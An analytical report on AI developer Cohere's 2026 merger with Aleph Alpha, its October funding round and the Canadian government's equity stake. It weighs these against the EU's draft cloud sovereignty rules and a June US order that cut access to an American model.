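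Cohere might do better as a supplier to a European cloud company. If Deutsche Telekom ran Command A+ with its own staff, the auditor would examine Deutsche Telekom's ownership. Cohere would have to stay out of daily operations, since a subcontractor that helps provide the service must also meet the rules on control. At level 3, Deutsche Telekom could still use foreign software if it blocked any way to disrupt the software remotely, allowed audits of the security-related source code and had a replacement ready.

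Level 4 goes further and bars any foreign company from controlling the software's design, maintenance or future development. A private version of Command that only Cohere can improve seems to fail this requirement. The free version has a better chance because its licence lets Deutsche Telekom modify it and keep developing it without Cohere, though Deutsche Telekom would also need the people and computers to do so. It is also unclear whether the rule covers weights, because EU law defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

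The levels have two large gaps for someone worried about another shutdown. They don't cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips and still depend on Washington for replacements. They also apply only to cloud services. A ministry that installs Cohere's model on its own disconnected computers is probably not buying a cloud service, and it could install the model whatever level Cohere would reach.

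European authorities have already blocked at least one purchase over foreign ownership without the new law. In May the Dutch authorities stopped the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that runs the country's digital identity system. The servers would have stayed in the Netherlands, but their owner would have been subject to American law. A Canadian owner would have posed a smaller legal risk, though the EU's draft treats American and Canadian owners the same unless the Commission approves one of them.

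Critics disagree about whether the draft is too strict or too weak. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, calls ownership and jurisdiction blunt and arguably ineffective tests. Cohere's case partly supports that objection, since Washington would find it harder to stop a Canadian model running offline on-site in Germany than a European cloud service that constantly needs new American chips. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the draft is too weak and will probably preserve the present dependence on a few foreign providers, three of which control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission.

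Cohere could gain from another part of the draft, which applies to AI systems as well as cloud services. Public buyers would have to give some credit for technology developed in Europe, and the Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120. Research at Aleph Alpha's site in Heidelberg might earn Cohere some of these points even if control of the company stayed in Toronto. The points could decide a close competition, but they would not make up for a much weaker model.

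The draft was still a proposal on 18 November, the date of the latest version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament and the national governments can still change the levels. After the law enters into force, governments would have a year to assess their risks, and public bodies would have up to another year to leave an unsuitable cloud service.

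## What Canada and European investors paid for

Under the EU's draft rules, a supplier's ownership would be decisive for sensitive work, and Cohere's ownership was changing throughout 2026. In April it agreed to combine with the German AI developer Aleph Alpha. In October Cohere raised money from investors including a German retail group, a Canadian telecom company and the Canadian government. Most of these plans were under way before the June order. The order may have influenced the Canadian government's decision to buy a stake for up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion), though the government did not cite the order as a reason.

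| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ottawa awards Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing power |
| September 2025 | Cohere raises US$100 million at a value of US$7 billion |
| April 2026 | Cohere agrees to combine with Aleph Alpha |
| 4 June 2026 | Carney launches Canada's C$2.3 billion AI strategy |
| **12 June 2026** | **The Commerce Department issues the June order** |
| 16 September 2026 | Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign the definitive merger agreement |
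| 29 October 2026 | Cohere announces the first part of its new funding round, including the federal stake |

### The Aleph Alpha merger

Aleph Alpha started in Heidelberg in 2019, and many German politicians hoped it would become a home-grown rival to OpenAI. By 2024 it had given up competing to build the largest models and was selling software that helps companies and public bodies use AI. One of its main backers was Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and runs Stackit, the cloud provider that Gomez mentioned in Rome.

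Under the April deal, Cohere's shareholders were to own roughly 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's shareholders the rest, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Press reports valued the company at about $20 billion, which would make Aleph Alpha's share worth about $2 billion. That split makes the deal closer to a takeover than to a merger of equals.

Fortune described three problems that the deal was meant to ease for countries other than the United States and China. These countries need a niche in the AI economy, they need computing power from supply chains that those two countries mostly control, and they depend on foreign technology to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. The merger helps most with finding a niche, because Aleph Alpha brings German public-sector customers and engineers who know them. It helps much less with computing power, since the combined company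 still needs Nvidia's chips. Cohere had little to offer on defense against AI-assisted attacks until it bought the security company AISLE in the autumn.

In his June article for Fortune (2026), Gomez called the technology alliance between Canada and Germany "a practical blueprint" for countries that want advanced AI without giving up self-determination. By then the companies had announced their deal but had not yet combined.

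The September agreement still needed regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). On 29 October, Cohere was in the "final steps" of the purchase (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The merger had therefore not closed when the new investors came in, and its status in early December is unclear.

### The October funding round

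On 29 October Cohere announced the "initial close" of its Series E, its latest sale of shares to private investors, meaning that the first investors had signed and the company was still looking for more. Cohere said its target for the whole round was C$7 billion but declined to disclose how much investors had committed so far. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Chadwick, Cohere's chief financial officer, said the first close included "most of it". Cohere called the round the largest private financing by a Canadian technology company.

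Schwarz Group led the round and had earlier committed US$600 million to it. Bell Ventures, the European investment firm Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government were new investors. Nvidia, the Montreal firm Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had invested in Cohere before. If Ottawa pays its full C$1.6 billion, it will provide about 23% of the target, nearly twice as much as Schwarz's known commitment.

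Two different valuations circulated that day. Cohere gave C$35.7 billion, and Bloomberg gave US$20.5 billion. They fit together as follows:

1. Ottawa's maximum was C$1.6 billion, or US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar.
2. At that rate, Cohere's C$35.7 billion is about US$25.4 billion.
3. Bloomberg's figure leaves out the new money. If the round reaches its target of about US$5 billion, adding that gives US$25.5 billion.

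Cohere's valuation therefore assumes that it will raise the full amount. On that assumption, Ottawa's C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. If Cohere then issued new shares to the German owners in the Aleph Alpha merger, Ottawa's stake would fall to about 4%. Both figures are just under the 5% at which the EU's draft would require a cloud provider to disclose an owner.

Several of the investors also do business with Cohere. Bell is a customer, Nvidia makes the chips that Cohere trains its models on, and Schwarz would earn money if Cohere's customers ran their models on Stackit. This gives them reasons to invest beyond the expected return on the shares. Nvidia, for example, could lose part of its investment and still profit if Cohere spent the rest on chips. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence that US$20.5 billion was a fair price than a pension fund's would be.

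### What Ottawa gets

The federal money comes in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. The company made five, as listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026):

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
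- remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada
- invest in research partnerships and opportunities for students and recent graduates
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The computing promise is slightly larger than the federal investment, so in a sense Cohere has agreed to spend all of that investment in Canada. If it raises the full round, it could still spend up to C$5.3 billion elsewhere. The promise is modest by the industry's standards. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. At that price, US$1.2 billion would build a little over 20 megawatts, less than half of what Humain is due to provide for Cohere in Saudi Arabia. Renting would give Cohere more capacity for the same money, but only for a few years.

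Canada had already supported Cohere with the C$240 million award and its software contracts. By the spring of 2026, Canada had "chosen Cohere as its global champion", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026). The October stake could cost about 70% as much as the C$2.3 billion national AI strategy, and it is unclear whether any of the strategy's money will pay for it.

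Unlike the earlier support, a shareholding would let taxpayers gain directly if Cohere became more valuable. With a grant, the government gains only indirectly, through taxes and jobs. With 4.5% of the shares, Ottawa would also have a stake worth C$3.2 billion if Cohere's value doubled to about C$71 billion, before later share sales reduced its percentage. If Cohere failed, Ottawa could lose everything it had put in.

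### The case for public money

Carney announced the stake at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. Earlier that day he had published Canada's first national security strategy in 20 years. He called the stake "an investment in choice, in security", and argued that sovereignty now depends on whether a country can build, adopt and govern AI on its own terms. He reasoned that if Cohere grows faster, more businesses and governments can decide where their sensitive data is stored and who sees it.

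Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, gave a more traditional economic reason. Promising Canadian technology companies have often moved to the United States or sold themselves to American buyers, and Solomon said founders "should not have to leave Canada" to succeed around the world. Gomez had taken the same view in June 2025, when he said selling Cohere would be a "failure".

Cohere's three founders published a blog post with the funding announcement, arguing about who gets to build frontier AI. They oppose what the headline of Dina's article calls "frontier fatalism", evidently the belief that a few companies in the United States and China have already won and that everyone else should buy or download what they make. Cohere's best model has fallen far behind on test scores, which a fatalist could cite as evidence, but the founders can reply that the belief is self-fulfilling. If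 investors refuse to fund a company because it is behind, it cannot buy the computers it needs to catch up, and its failure then seems to confirm their judgment. In the federal announcement, Cohere said it had started in Canada because it believed the country could build companies "capable of competing at the highest level globally".

This argument gives investors a reason not to dismiss Cohere on its present scores alone, but it doesn't establish how much money would be enough. Moonshot and other Chinese developers came close to Fable 5 over the summer, which is evidence that a company outside the leading American group can catch up. But they started much closer to the frontier than Cohere.

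Carney also said that Canada was investing on a "commercial basis". But if US$20.5 billion was an attractive price, private investors could have supplied Ottawa's share of the round. They may have been unwilling to provide the full amount, in which case Ottawa made the round larger by accepting a risk that private investors had declined. Or Ottawa may have bought shares that others would gladly have taken, in order to obtain the promises about jobs, computing and the headquarters. In that case, it added little to Cohere's resources but gained some influence over where the company spends them. Cohere has not said how much private investors offered, so it's hard to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

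### Price, scale and favouritism

Four days later, Riehl (2026) discussed the controversy over the stake in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*. One obvious objection is the price. Investors paid roughly 50 times Cohere's annual recurring revenue (ARR), which was probably about $400 million at the end of September. Shares in established software companies usually sell for well under 20 times yearly revenue. If Cohere grew by another 165% in the next year, the October price would be about 19 times its new ARR, which would no longer look extraordinary. If growth slowed to 50% a year, it would take between two and three years to reach that multiple.

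The price was already high a year earlier. Cohere was worth $7 billion in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firm Cohere Valued at $7 Billion After Raising $100 Million*. By October 2026 its value had risen 2.9-fold and its ARR 2.65-fold. Whatever the exact ARR was in 2025, investors therefore paid only about a tenth more per dollar of ARR than they had before anybody worried about an American shutdown. Even if Ottawa overpaid, as it may have, it did not pay a large premium because of the events of June.

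The objection about scale is harder to answer. In November, BetaKit reported a stock market value of nearly $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, about 50 times Cohere's value including the full round. Anthropic could match Cohere's entire C$7 billion by selling new shares worth 0.4% of the company. Patience's doubts about Cohere's far richer rivals and Röttger's advice to bargain for access to American models both rest on gaps like this.

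Cohere could be very profitable with models well behind the frontier if it sold excellent document search and private deployments to banks and ministries. But Canada promised "far more advanced models" in its announcement, and Carney presented the stake as a matter of security. Ottawa might make money on its shares and still lack a Canadian model good enough to replace an American one in a crisis.

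Governments that support a single company also create conflicts of interest. Ottawa now owns shares in Cohere, buys its products, might regulate it and would decide on any export permits. Suppose a federal department wants an AI assistant and a smaller Canadian company such as Augure offers a better one than Cohere. The department's officials know the prime minister has said "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed", and they may choose Cohere without anyone telling them to. Two departments gave Cohere contracts without competition in March, before the government owned any shares.

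The government could have supported Cohere by buying more from it. The two contracts from March are together worth about C$2.3 million, and the stake could cost nearly 700 times as much. A large purchase tests a product, because employees have to use it and the department can decline to renew. But to finance the training of new models this way, the government would have had to buy far more software than federal departments could sensibly use, so purchases could not have replaced the investment entirely.

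### Whether Cohere has to stay

Doubts about whether Cohere would stay Canadian arose before the Aleph Alpha deal was public. On 13 April, at a committee hearing on Canada's AI sovereignty, Conservative MP Raquel Dancho asked Joelle Pineau whether Cohere would remain Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada, and reminded her of the C$240 million from Ottawa (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere will ‘always’ remain headquartered in Canada, Pineau says*). Pineau said she was "fully confident" that much of Cohere's work would stay in the country, but that it was not her role to comment on the headquarters. Dancho posted a clip online and called the answer "not definitive". The next day Pineau wrote that Canada was Cohere's home and that "we will always remain headquartered here".

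The October commitment is stronger than that post because Ottawa can hold back money. If Ottawa paid in four equal parts and Cohere broke a promise after the third, Ottawa could keep the last C$400 million. It would still own the shares it had bought with the first C$1.2 billion, but could get that money back only if the contract allowed it. Ottawa's announcement contained no payment schedule, penalties or right to repayment. Its leverage also shrinks with each payment, and it may finish paying before 2030, when the promises on jobs and computing fall due.

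As an ordinary shareholder with less than 5%, Canada could not block a decision that the other owners supported. It might have negotiated a special share with a veto, as some governments have done with defence companies, but it did not announce one. The Investment Canada Act already allows the government to review foreign takeovers and block any that would harm national security, so a sudden sale to an American company was unlikely to succeed even without the October promise.

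A more gradual shift of ownership and work abroad would be harder to stop. Dancho had asked about ownership as well as the headquarters, but Cohere promised only to keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada. Foreign investors could come to own most of the shares. The company could also move its best researchers to Berlin, London or San Francisco and train its main models in Saudi Arabia while keeping its head office in Toronto. The promise of 1,000 jobs limits this somewhat, but it does not require any of those employees to work on the models, and Ottawa's security argument depends on having people in Canada who know how to build the next model.

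Schwarz and the German government have the opposite worry. They want enough research and computing in Germany for Aleph Alpha's old customers to rely on. While Cohere is growing, it can satisfy both countries by hiring in both. If it has to cut costs, the German jobs are probably less secure, because only the Canadian promises are tied to public money.

### How much the shutdown mattered

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their deal seven weeks before the June order, and Carney launched the Canadian strategy eight days before it, so the order cannot have caused either. The September merger agreement was the normal next step after the April deal. The shutdown might have made German and Canadian officials more eager for the merger to succeed, but the companies still needed months of legal work.

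The funding round was also planned before the order, according to an April report in Fortune. Schwarz, the lead investor, probably committed its US$600 million as part of the merger plan, which would mean it decided before the order too. The valuation changed little, from about $20 billion for the combined company in April to $20.5 billion before new money in October. If the October figure leaves out Aleph Alpha, Cohere's own value rose 14% from about $18 billion, and its revenue probably grew faster than that over the same months.

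McLauchlan noted that in September the Globe and Mail reported talks about US$2–3 billion from the Canadian government and existing investors. By late October the target for the round was about US$5 billion. The increase came more than two months after Fable 5 had returned, so new investors or Cohere's recent growth explain it better than sudden alarm in June. Still, a general worry about American suppliers may have helped Cohere find those new investors.

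The federal stake is the decision the order is most likely to have affected. No federal plan to buy shares in Cohere appears to have been public before June. Two days after the order, Carney argued that Canada would be wrong to accept such dependence on one supplier. By September his government was in talks to invest. This sequence is consistent with the shutdown having persuaded ministers to go further, or to do so sooner.

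However, neither Carney nor Solomon mentioned the June order in the federal announcement. Carney told reporters that the most powerful AI systems belonged to "a very small number of companies, in a very small number of countries", which had been just as true in May, before the order. More broadly, he wanted the summit to advance an alliance of middle powers that would depend less on the United States, and trade disputes had given him reasons to want one long before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. He may have avoided mentioning the order out of tact, since Canada was negotiating with Washington.

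The shutdown therefore probably made the stake easier to justify and may have brought the decision forward. But Canada had good reason to consider investing anyway, because it had already chosen Cohere as its champion and Cohere was already looking for money. Neither side has disclosed when they first discussed a federal shareholding. If those talks began before 12 June, the order would have had even less influence on the decision.
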